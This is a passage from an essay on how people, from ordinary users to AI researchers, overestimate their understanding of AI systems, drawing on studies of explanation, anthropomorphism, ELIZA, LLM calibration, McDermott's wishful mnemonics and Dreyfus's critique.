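Forty people took part by video call with a researcher present, and 107 worked alone online. Both groups rated their understanding repeatedly on a seven-point scale. A 4 meant knowing which pieces of information mattered most, and a 7 meant knowing the exact effect of every value and how the values affected one another. The average ratings were:

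| Stage | With a researcher | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After trying to predict its decisions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The same participants rated how well they understood the model and were also tested on it. They had learned something, but much less than their ratings implied. On eight questions about what the model would predict, those with a researcher present got 2.85 right on average and those working alone got 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing.

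The people working alone rated their understanding at 4.33 after at most a few minutes with a table of predictions, before they had seen any explanation of the software's decisions. The explanations raised that rating by only 0.42, so most of their confidence came before them.

Writing out an explanation led people to lower their ratings of their own understanding when a researcher was present, but made no reliable difference to the ratings of people working alone. Those working alone spent an average of 6.7 minutes on the explanation, compared with 10.9 minutes for those with a researcher present. Their ratings fell only after they saw their marks, by about a point. That drop is much larger than any in the zipper experiments, but the two are not directly comparable, because people who learn they have failed a test have a good reason to lower their ratings.

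Participants rated how well they understood how the model worked, and were then tested on what it would do, which are two of the three kinds of understanding. They overrated themselves on the first and did poorly on the second, even though the model had only seven inputs. They were educated people with little knowledge of AI, and Chromik and colleagues caution that doctors or risk managers might reason differently. A few participants were more careful. One noticed that a single fact had an unusually strong effect for one borrower, realised that the facts must be influencing one another and began to investigate. Others decided that the model was "illogical" when it broke their rule.

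### Doctors and algorithms

The loan study shows that people overrate their understanding of an AI system, but it does not show that they overrate it more than their understanding of other things. Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge (2021) compared algorithms with human doctors in *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence*. Participants rated how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm reaches a medical decision, tried to explain the process, and then rated their understanding again.

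People first claimed to understand the doctor's decision better than the algorithm's. After they tried to explain the decision, their ratings of their own understanding fell more for the doctor, because they had already noticed some of their ignorance about the algorithm but had been unaware of most of their ignorance about the doctor.

Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner (2022) suggest a reason in *The Human Black-Box*. People have an intuitive sense of how they would make a decision, and they assume that another person would make it in much the same way. They are less ready to assume this about an algorithm. A patient who has never read a scan can imagine a doctor looking at one and noticing something odd, and may then feel they know how the doctor reached the diagnosis.

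As far as the general public is concerned, this counts to some extent against Yudkowsky's claim that the problem is unusually acute in AI. If AI attracted more false understanding than anything else, the algorithm should have produced the larger drop. Instead, people overrated their grasp of an ordinary human judgement more than that of a machine's.

But a human doctor sets a high bar for comparison, because people may feel they understand one another better than anything else. Yudkowsky was comparing AI with other sciences, such as chemistry, and the experiment included none of them. He also worried mainly about people who build AI or make promises about it, and they may not share a patient's sense that an algorithm is mysterious.

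The result may also depend on how the machine comes across to users. An "algorithm" that classifies scans sounds like equipment, but a chatbot whose replies describe thinking about a problem and changing its mind encourages users to imagine a person. They might then feel they understand it the way they feel they understand a doctor. If so, the false confidence that Cadario and colleagues found in people's understanding of human minds would extend to some machines.

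They also found that briefly explaining how the algorithm works made people feel they understood it better and made them more willing to use it. This is useful if the algorithm is good. But the lenders in the loan study also felt better informed after receiving explanations, and still predicted the model's decisions poorly. A company could therefore win users' trust with an explanation that leaves them little better at predicting when its product will fail.

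### What people say they know about AI, and what they know

Surveys reach many more people than experiments do, but they usually measure either confidence or knowledge. In the 2024 Ipsos AI Monitor, a poll of adults in 32 countries, some people evidently felt they understood AI without feeling they knew where it is used. About two-thirds said they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only about half said they knew which products and services use it.

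The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked in its poll *Americans have mixed views of AI and an appetite for regulation* what happens when someone puts a question to a chatbot. The most common reply, from 45% of respondents, was that the chatbot looks the answer up in a database. Only 28% said that it predicts words from patterns it has learned.

We can't subtract one poll's result from the other's, because Ipsos questioned people in many countries and Searchlight only Americans. If the same people had answered both, and two-thirds claimed a good understanding while 28% knew about word prediction, at least 39% would have claimed to understand AI without picking the right answer. The questions also differed. A person can know what AI is, in the sense of recognising a spam filter and a chess program as examples, and still be wrong about how a chatbot works.

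People could also choose the right answer, "word prediction", from the list just because they had heard the phrase. The woman in the Canberra example knew it but could not complete her explanation. Some of those who chose the database may have been thinking of chatbots that search the web before they answer, which would make their mistake smaller. Others may have been guessing. The poll therefore shows that most Americans do not know a basic fact about chatbots, but it does not show how many of them think they do.

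To measure the gap properly, researchers need both kinds of answer from the same people, as in the loan study. Yueqiao Jin and colleagues (2025) took a step towards this for chatbots in *GLAT*. They wrote a 20-question test of knowledge about generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures or other material) and checked it on 355 university students. When learners did tasks with a chatbot's help, their test scores predicted their performance better than their ratings of their own skill did. Self-ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a test, although this result alone does not show whether people rate themselves too high or too low.

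Keil takes a milder view of ignorance than these figures might suggest. *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) argues that people get by with a rough framework of how things work because they can judge and rely on what others know. A driver needs to know that her brakes sound wrong and that a mechanic can fix them. By this standard, a chatbot user who believes the answers come from a database is no worse off than a driver who can't explain hydraulics, as long as the user knows when to distrust the answers.

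Believing that a chatbot retrieves stored answers may mislead her on that point, because she may expect it either to find the right answer or to report that it found nothing. But a chatbot composes its replies piece by piece, so it can produce a plausible title for a book that doesn't exist.

### Using AI can inflate confidence in oneself

People may also become overconfident about their own work or knowledge after using AI. This differs from the illusion of explanatory depth, in which they overestimate how well they understand the machine.

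Daniela da Silva Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues (2026) studied how accurately people judge their own performance when they use AI in *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*. According to the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology's news release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, they ran two experiments in which about 500 people answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, half of them with ChatGPT and half without. The researchers promised extra money to people who judged their own performance accurately, so nobody had a financial reason to exaggerate.

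People who used ChatGPT did better on a test but overestimated how well they had done. In the first experiment, users scored about three points above the usual level on the 20-question test and overestimated their scores by about four points. Most users rarely sent more than one message per question. They often pasted the question in and accepted the reply without checking it.

In tests without AI, people with low scores usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. It vanished among ChatGPT users, who overestimated themselves whatever their level. A likely reason is that when users all paste in the same questions and accept similar replies, their scores depend much less on their own ability, so strong and weak reasoners differ less in their results. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* also notes that part of the Dunning–Kruger effect is a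 statistical artefact, though researchers disagree about how much.

Welsch draws a more surprising conclusion, that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". But HIIT describes these people as the users who *considered themselves* more AI literate, and people who rate themselves highly on one question may well do so on another. The result could therefore mean that knowledge of AI makes people overconfident, or only that confident people are confident about several things. Testing what they actually knew about AI would help distinguish between these explanations.

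People in the study estimated their own performance, but their estimates may also show how well they understand the chatbot. A man who copies every answer from ChatGPT and then estimates his score is estimating ChatGPT's score. If he guesses 17 and the score is 13, he has overestimated how often ChatGPT would be right. If a newer model answered nearly every question correctly, the same guess would be accurate even though he had learned nothing.

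Internet searches had a similar effect before chatbots. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, asked people how well they could answer questions on various subjects without help. People who had first looked up explanations of unrelated subjects online rated their ability higher than people who had not searched. Meyers and colleagues found roughly the reverse with zippers and snow, where failing to produce an explanation lowered people's confidence about other subjects. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may count whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge, and predicts that the illusion will grow as access becomes easier.

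If so, a chatbot could also make people overrate their understanding of chatbots. A user who asks one how it works will get a fluent paragraph about training and word prediction within seconds, and may think they understand the chatbot because the paragraph was easy to read.

Fernandes proposes that AI systems ask users to explain their reasoning further, so that users have to face their "illusion of knowledge". This is close to the third step of Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, and the loan study gives a reason to doubt that it would be enough. The people working alone online in that study also had to write an explanation, but they hurried through it and remained almost as confident as before. They changed their minds only when they saw how many of the model's decisions they had got wrong.

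## Judging machines as if they were people

A program that plays chess or replies in sentences gives people more reason to imagine a mind inside it than a zipper or a loan model does. They may then feel that they understand the program because they feel they understand people.

### Consulting one's own mind

To guess whether a friend would be angry if you read her letters, you imagine how you would feel if someone read yours. This takes no theory of anger, and the guess is usually good because your minds work in much the same way. Bonezzi and colleagues think the same habit makes patients feel they know how a doctor reached a diagnosis.

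Judging a machine as if it were a person produces an answer whether or not the machine thinks like one. A chess player can ask himself what the computer is "planning" and have an idea within a second, just as he would with a human opponent, but he can't tell from the idea itself that it came from the wrong model. People who can easily predict what a friend will do usually know that friend well, so when they easily come up with a prediction about a machine, they may feel that they know the machine too.

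Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked himself whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive. He found her attractive and treated this as a fact about her that any creature would notice.

*Social Cognition Unbound*, an article in Current Directions in Psychological Science, names three main factors that affect how likely people are to treat something nonhuman as human: how readily knowledge about people comes to mind, how much they want company, and how much they want to make sense of what is around them. The last matters most for Yudkowsky's argument. If people treat a machine as human partly because it puzzles them, they may stop being puzzled before they have learned anything about it.

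### The computer that could not move

Yudkowsky cites an experiment about God as evidence that people anthropomorphize even when doing so contradicts their stated beliefs. In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) played eight short taped stories to university students. In one, a boy trapped in a river starts to pray while God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world, and God soon pushes a rock aside to free him.

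After each story, the students heard statements and had about two seconds to say whether each had been in the story. Some concerned facts, such as whether the boy was swimming alone. Others, such as "God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy", gave God a human limitation that the story had not mentioned. A God who can do many things at once could have answered both prayers together, so anyone who thought this statement was in the story had added the limitation themselves.

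On a questionnaire, 94% of the students said God could perform many mental activities at once, and none said God was in only one place at a time. They were right about 86.2% of the plain facts but only 38.8% of the statements about God's limitations.

Fifteen other students heard the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a supercomputer of the year 4093. Barrett and Keil first read them a description of it twice. Pairs of microscopic disks, one to sense and one to act, covered every square centimetre of the Earth. Uncomp had no central processor, its disks did not move, and it could do different things in many places at once. In a quiz on this description, 14 of the 15 students made no mistakes and the other made one. Yet they then got only 49.1% of the statements about Uncomp's limitations right, compared with 81.5% of those about plain facts. Some remembered the stories as saying that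 Uncomp moved.

This fits the mechanism well, since the students had just shown that they knew the machine was nothing like a person. Barrett and Keil suggest that the description was too new and complicated to apply quickly, so the students used their idea of a human being instead. But the group was small, the machine was imaginary, and the students humanised it less than God. Barrett and Keil had included Uncomp mainly to check whether the wording of the stories alone was producing the effect.

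A second study showed that people can avoid the mistake. Students read the stories in print, with as much time as they liked. One group read about three invented beings and could look back at descriptions of their powers. They got 85.6% of the statements about limitations right, not far below their 92.6% for plain facts. An engineer who can consult a program's specification is in much the same position as these students, while someone chatting with a program in real time is closer to the students who heard about Uncomp on tape. In a later review, Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2016) likewise conclude that adults distinguish supernatural minds from human ones when asked directly, but much less in their implicit responses.

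Barrett and Keil report that the students distorted the stories without realising it. The researchers did not ask the students how well they thought they understood Uncomp, so the experiment supports only the first half of the proposed mechanism, that people apply a human model to something that isn't human. It doesn't show that doing so gives them a feeling of understanding.

### What ELIZA did

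The best-known case of people humanising a real program is thirty years older. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that could hold a typed conversation. A separate list of keywords and rules, called a script, determined its replies. The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's remarks back into questions. According to Weizenbaum, the largest list so far had about 50 keywords. The program worked as follows:

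1. It scanned the typed sentence from left to right for keywords. If it reached a comma or full stop, it kept only the phrase with the first keyword in it.
2. As it scanned, it swapped first-person and second-person words, so that "my" became "your".
3. If it found several keywords, it used the one with the highest rank. "Everybody" outranked "I", because people who say "everybody" often have someone particular in mind.
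4. It tried the templates attached to that keyword until one matched, and used it to split the sentence into numbered parts.
5. It inserted some of those parts into a stock phrase. The next time the same template matched, it moved on to the next phrase on the list.
6. If it found no keyword, it printed a remark such as "Please go on", or sometimes a reply that it had prepared from an earlier sentence containing "my".

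Suppose a man types "Well, my brother ignores me." The program discards "Well", finds the keyword "my" and changes the rest to "your brother ignores you". The script lists "brother" as a family word, so the sentence matches a template of "your", a family word and whatever follows. The program adds the last part of the sentence to one of the template's stock phrases, "Who else in your family", and prints "Who else in your family ignores you". If the man then types "Nothing happened today", which contains no keyword, the program may print "Earlier you said your brother ignores you". He could easily believe that it had seen through his attempt to change the subject.

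Weizenbaum had his program imitate a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming foolish. If a patient says he went for a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that she has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the speaker, who then credits his partner with background knowledge and insight to defend his impression of being understood.

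Joseph Weizenbaum was startled by how people reacted to his program ELIZA. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. He later wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". People now use the term "ELIZA effect" for reading understanding into a program because its output resembles what a person would say.

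The famous story about the secretary is weaker evidence than it seems. She may simply have preferred not to discuss her life in front of her employer. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, without supposing that the diary understands them. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) also shows that Weizenbaum's famous sample conversation, with an unnamed "young lady", exists in several versions. In one from March 1965 she hopes to get along with her father, but in the published version it is her mother. The project's researchers suspect that Weizenbaum drew on more than one conversation. He reported that some users were very hard to convince that the program was not human, but he did not say how many.

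Weizenbaum thought that explaining a program in plain language would stop it from seeming magical, because the observer would think, "I could have written that". His view was reasonable for a program that relied on a few dozen keywords. Nobody can yet explain a large language model this way, so its users have to judge it mostly by its output.

### Why chess looked harder than seeing

People who use their own minds as a guide may also misjudge which abilities will be hard to build. A chess player feels the effort of working out what happens if she moves her bishop, but not of recognising the bishop or picking it up without knocking over the pawn beside it. So she assumes that choosing the move is the hard part.

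People find playing chess harder than recognizing the pieces, but for a programmer in the 1950s, chess was the easier task to program. The rules fit on a page, and a program can try moves one after another. A photograph of a chessboard might consist of a million numbers, each recording the brightness of one point. Moving a lamp changes nearly all of these numbers, even if the pieces stay where they are. People adjust for such changes unconsciously, so they cannot tell a programmer how they do it.

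In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had already forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years. A person needs considerable intelligence to play chess well, so their reasoning makes sense if chess machines resemble chess players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could do very little except play chess, and it won partly by examining about 200 million positions a second, which no person can do.

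The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution had been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and humans are not yet very good at it.

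The paradox has not held up well as a law about what machines can do, since neural networks now routinely recognise objects and transcribe speech. It also depends on which examples one chooses. Proving new theorems was hard for both people and machines for decades, and telling a light grey from a dark one is easy for both. The more dependable lesson is that how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how hard it will be to program. A researcher could therefore promise too much in good faith, because if his program already did what he considered the hard part, he would expect the rest to follow quickly.

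### From performance to competence

The expectations placed on chess also depended on the assumption that abilities go together in machines as they do in people. Rodney Brooks (2017), a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, describes this error in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* as confusing performance with competence. He argues that we see how well a person does one task and estimate from it how well they would do others. This works for people. A nurse can assume that a doctor who has passed final examinations can take a temperature, because almost nobody learns enough to pass without also learning to do that, but a machine may acquire the harder ability without the easier one.

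Brooks gives the example of a photograph of people playing frisbee in a park. We expect anyone who can describe the picture that way to know roughly how far a person can throw a frisbee, and that people can't eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the description but could not answer questions about either. Today's chatbots can answer them. This makes it harder to check the inference from one ability to related ones, because a system that can do many things gives its users far more successes to generalise from and fewer obvious signs of where its abilities end.

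### What people expect after one right answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people make this inference. They asked people recruited online how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and tracking the positions of players on a football pitch.

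People generalised from one answer to another in ways that are sensible when judging a person. For most random pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change what they expected on the other. A right answer about a television comedy, for example, did not affect what they expected in arithmetic. When expectations did change, they changed in fairly predictable ways, such as when a wrong answer in chemistry was likely to affect what people expected on a question about metabolism.

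People could be quite wrong about which questions a model would answer correctly. After seeing Meta's Llama-2 answer a question about the philosopher David Hume's theory of morality, they became more confident that it would answer another moral question. But it failed to say which of two acts was clearly wrong, stabbing a man in the heart or taking away a son's games for skipping school. It also tracked the players correctly in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording.

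Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable model can serve its users worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. A user tests both and correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic, so she gives it ten arithmetic problems and gets ten right answers. She wrongly concludes that the second is good at mathematics generally, so she gives it ten problems of each kind and gets all ten elementary calculus problems wrong. The second model can do everything the first can, but she has to find the ten errors among its thirty answers.

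To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers trained a small language model on the survey responses to predict what people would believe, and compared its predictions with the answers of eight models. A model's score rose by *b* for a right answer and by *α*(1 − *b*) for a wrong one, where *b* is how likely people thought the model was to be right. A wrong answer therefore scored higher when people had doubted the model. The number *α* sets how heavily mistakes count. With *α* at 1, they count as much as successes, which suits someone who would use a model if it seemed more than 50% likely to be right. With *α* at 99, the score suits someone who would use it only if that likelihood seemed to be above 99%.

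Vafa and colleagues scaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest at the 50% level (0.569) but lowest at the 99% level (0.379), just behind much weaker models such as Alpaca (0.392). The researchers conclude that more capable models can induce false confidence. The examples show that this can happen, but GPT-4's fall from first to last is weak evidence of it. The gap at the 99% level is about 0.01, and the result is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on predicted beliefs instead of real ones. All eight models are also several generations old.

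### Defining a concept and using it

Exams for people rely on the same inference, and developers use many of them as benchmarks for AI models. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains when the inference is justified. An exam can include only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but it works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. A pupil who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake. A model that can misunderstand the concept in ways no person would may pass those questions and still fail elsewhere. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the painted villages that supposedly gave a Russian empress a false impression of prosperity.

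Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to recognise examples of the concepts they had defined, produce their own and edit others. They failed at producing examples 40% of the time, and at editing them just as often. For recognising examples, the published failure rate is 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. Guessing between yes and no is wrong half the time, so the models answered about 28% of the questions wrongly.

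In another test, models produced either an example or a non-example of a concept, and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o often contradicted itself, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is again no better than guessing. OpenAI's later o3-mini, which works through a problem in steps before answering, scored only 0.03. Some of the inconsistency had therefore disappeared within about a year, but o3-mini still did badly on a broader automatic test in which models graded their own answers to new questions.

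The weakest part of Mancoridis and colleagues' argument is their assumption that a person who can define a concept can also use it. Some students in Shtulman's study of evolution had learned the phrase "survival of the fittest" but fitted it into a mistaken theory. A teacher who asked them only for the phrase would have overestimated their understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed this problem by requiring models to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition. Models that did both were only modestly more likely to succeed on later tasks. The paper also includes failures that no competent person would make. But the researchers did not give the same tasks to people, so the study cannot show how much larger the gap between defining and applying a concept is in models than in people.

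### Judging an answer by how it sounds

In ordinary use, people usually judge a model's answer without having the correct answer to compare it with. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). In their experiments, 301 people in the United States each read 40 questions, along with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to check the answers.

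Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 59 or 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The models' own internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the right answer about 75 to 78% of the time. So the models contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached participants.

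Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at picking out the right answers. This makes sense if they were judging the model as they would a person, since someone who can talk at length about a subject usually knows something about it. But a language model can produce a long explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people judged the answers better.

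People also overestimated how often the models answered multiple-choice questions correctly, but the choice of questions may have exaggerated this. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and Google's PaLM2 50%. People used to more reliable answers had no way to know that these would be worse. The choice of questions does not explain why people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

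### When the comparison with people works

Yudkowsky was writing about machine minds in general, most of which he expected to have nothing in common with ours. Large language models are a special case because they learn from text that people wrote. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn patterns in what people say, including their mistakes. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans showed that language models repeat common human misconceptions. Knowing what people wrongly believe about cracking their knuckles, for example, therefore gives some idea of what a model might get wrong.

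More recent models also resemble people in how they misjudge their own accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercially available models, found that they were "like people, too sure they are right". They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people. A user who predicted this by analogy with a human expert would have been right. Models that reason in steps gave more finely graded confidence estimates.

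Judging a machine as if it were a person sometimes predicts its behavior better than knowing that the program multiplies numbers. This probably works best for things that depend on the content of the text the model was trained on, such as popular errors and typical opinions, and less well for predicting which abilities go together. A model can imitate the way a confident expert writes without having learned what the expert had to learn first.

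Because the comparison partly works, its failures are also harder to notice. Someone who treated a chess computer as a person would soon find that it could not hold a conversation, but someone who treats a chatbot that way may be right for hours and have no reason to expect an exception. People do learn from exceptions. The model that Vafa and colleagues trained on their survey predicted a 46% chance, on average, that someone would revise their expectations after seeing a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. But Vafa and colleagues told participants which answers were wrong, and the people Steyvers and colleagues tested could seldom tell for themselves.

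## How names and demonstrations mislead researchers

People who judge a chatbot by its replies can't see what produces them. The AI researchers of the 1960s and 1970s had written their programs and could read every line, but some still overestimated what the programs did.

### A procedure called UNDERSTAND

The computer scientist Drew McDermott put part of the blame on the names programmers give their code. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he complained that his colleagues used wishful mnemonics, which name a piece of code after the mental ability the programmer hopes it will produce. Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his best-known example, in which a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is assuming what he ought to prove and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling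 the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it did some part of understanding.

Here is an invented procedure of the kind he had in mind:

```
UNDERSTAND(sentence)
    MEANING = empty set
    for each word in sentence
        if word is in KNOWLEDGE
            add KNOWLEDGE[word] to MEANING
    return MEANING
```

Suppose KNOWLEDGE pairs "dog" with ANIMAL, "man" with PERSON and "bit" with INJURE. For the sentence "The dog bit the man", the procedure returns ANIMAL, INJURE and PERSON. Its author reads this as "an animal injured a person" and is pleased. With meaningless labels, the same procedure looks like this:

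```
G0034(G0035)
    G0036 = empty set
    for each G0037 in G0035
        if G0037 is in G0038
            add G0038[G0037] to G0036
    return G0036
```

The computer does the same work, but a reader now sees a routine that looks up items in a table and collects the entries, and may think to ask what information is lost. The routine discards word order, so "The man bit the dog" gives the same result as "The dog bit the man." The author knew who had bitten whom only because he had read the sentence.

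Yudkowsky repeats another of McDermott's examples in *Truly Part of You*. A program might represent that happiness is a state of mind with an IS-A link between HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, the program represents only that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious".

Renaming can't show that a program fails to understand, since a program that did understand English would be just as baffling with meaningless labels. It is useful because it sends the researcher back to the evidence. In the example above, the second sentence exposed the fault. Programmers also need names they can read. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, distinguishes between naming code after what it does and naming it after what you would like it to do. By that standard, LOOK_UP_WORDS would have been a harmless name.

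McDermott was criticising programs he knew and did not count how many researchers had fooled themselves. His diagnosis fits Rozenblit and Keil's suggestion that people mistake knowing what a part is called for knowing how it works, although these researchers had made up the names themselves. It gives less support to Yudkowsky's view that the problem is unusually acute in AI. McDermott ended by professing his faith that people in other fields had "equally bad faults", but he offered no evidence. There is reason to doubt it, because no instrument measures understanding, whereas a chemist who labels a flask GOLD can soon find out whether it holds any.

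### The man who climbed a tree

Eleven years earlier, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had compared AI researchers with alchemists, who did mislabel their flasks, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. According to Philip Brey (2001), RAND recruited Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to evaluate its AI programme under Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Paul Armer, who hired him, had expected an impartial critic. The Wikipedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* reports that Armer delayed the paper before deciding that he should not suppress it just because he disliked its conclusion.

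Dreyfus found the same pattern across the field, with dramatic early success on simple tasks followed by unexpected difficulties. In translation, researchers quickly built a mechanical dictionary that replaced words one at a time. Five government agencies then spent about $16 million in ten years without getting a program that translated well. Dreyfus quotes the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who explained that researchers had solved a great many problems very fast and did not realise that these were the easy ones. A dictionary program can find a French word for every word of "He fished from the bank" and still use the word for a financial bank instead of a riverbank.

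Claims about chess programs grew as they passed from one person to the next. In 1958 Newell, Cliff Shaw and Simon described a program that they had not finished debugging but considered good in the opening. The following year the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the textbook replies into the middle game. At the same meeting the philosopher Michael Scriven said that machines could already play a good game. In October 1960 a ten-year-old beginner beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves.

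The researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. He later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal, so that every improvement counts as progress. The climber does get nearer the moon with each branch, but he can't learn from the distance he has covered that his method will stop working at the top of the tree.

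Dreyfus also tried to explain why AI's methods would stop working. He argued that a chess player notices an undefended rook by seeing the position as a whole, without checking every piece in turn, and then works through possible moves one by one. Programs could only work through the moves, and soon there were too many to check. People can also pick out what is essential in a problem, and can leave a word vague until the situation requires more precision. Dreyfus believed that digital computers could do none of this because they need every fact in explicit form. A man betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past races, but one day it may matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod. A program could never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them, it would sometimes miss something a person would notice.

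He concluded that intelligent activity falls into four areas, and that success in two of them had misled researchers about the others.

| Area | Dreyfus's examples | His verdict on digital computers | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word dictionaries | Suitable | As he expected |
| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses, draughts, reading a typed page | Suitable | As he expected |
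| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go | Suitable only to a small extent | Programs beat the best human players |
| Informal problems | Riddles, translation, recognising distorted patterns | Totally intractable | Neural networks translate and recognise patterns routinely |

Dreyfus was right about the programs of his time. Small improvements to the mechanical dictionary did not lead to good translation, and the chess champion that Simon expected within ten years took forty. But Dreyfus also wrote that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". In 1967 he lost a game of chess to Mac Hack, a program from MIT. Thirty years later, Deep Blue beat the world champion largely by searching through possible moves, a method Dreyfus had thought inadequate.

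The results in the last row are harder to judge, because Dreyfus had allowed that they might be possible. Citing the mathematician Claude Shannon, he accepted that a machine that worked with patterns and vague similarities might solve informal problems. He also accepted that a digital computer could in principle imitate any physical system that processes information, but he thought imitating the brain would take far too long. A neural network is roughly the kind of machine Shannon described, and it runs on digital chips. So Dreyfus mistook the real limits of hand-written rules for limits of the computer itself.

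He had also made a mistake much like the one he attacked. After a few years of slow progress, he concluded that "the boundary is near", but repeated failures with one method are no better a guide to what the next method can do than repeated successes are.

Brey writes that the AI researchers Newell and Simon vigorously criticised the report. In an MIT memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, Seymour Papert (1968) made fun of Dreyfus's later argument that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was right to reject that argument, since in 2024 a Google DeepMind robot arm beat every beginner it played.

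*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* also answers the charge of dishonesty, in a chapter titled "Liars?" that discusses whether Simon hid the difficulties. Dreyfus had written that Newell, Shaw and Simon kept silent while their program lost, but also that the field's optimism bordered on self-delusion. Only the charge of self-delusion would support Yudkowsky's claim that researchers believed they understood more than they did.

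### SHRDLU and its table of blocks

A few years after Papert's memo, a program at MIT seemed to answer Dreyfus's arguments about ordinary language. Terry Winograd wrote the program, SHRDLU, for his 1971 thesis, and a psychology journal devoted a whole issue to it the next year. Haigh tells its story in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM.

SHRDLU simulated a robot arm that could stack blocks of various shapes, sizes and colours on a table. The user typed questions and commands in English, and a screen showed the table as a line drawing. In the version of the dialogue in *SHRDLU the Robot*, Winograd begins by telling the program to pick up a big red block. The program searches its list of objects for one that is a block, red and big. The one it finds has a green cube on top, and the arm cannot lift a block with something on it, so the program first moves the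 cube to the table. Winograd then tells the program to find a block taller than "the one you are holding" and put "it" into the box. SHRDLU reports which block it has matched to the word "it".

SHRDLU could explain its own actions, point out when a question was ambiguous, and say whether anything on the table was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than whatever supported it. This was far more than ELIZA did by rearranging people's sentences into replies. Because SHRDLU used grammar and a model of the table together, it would not have confused the man with the dog.

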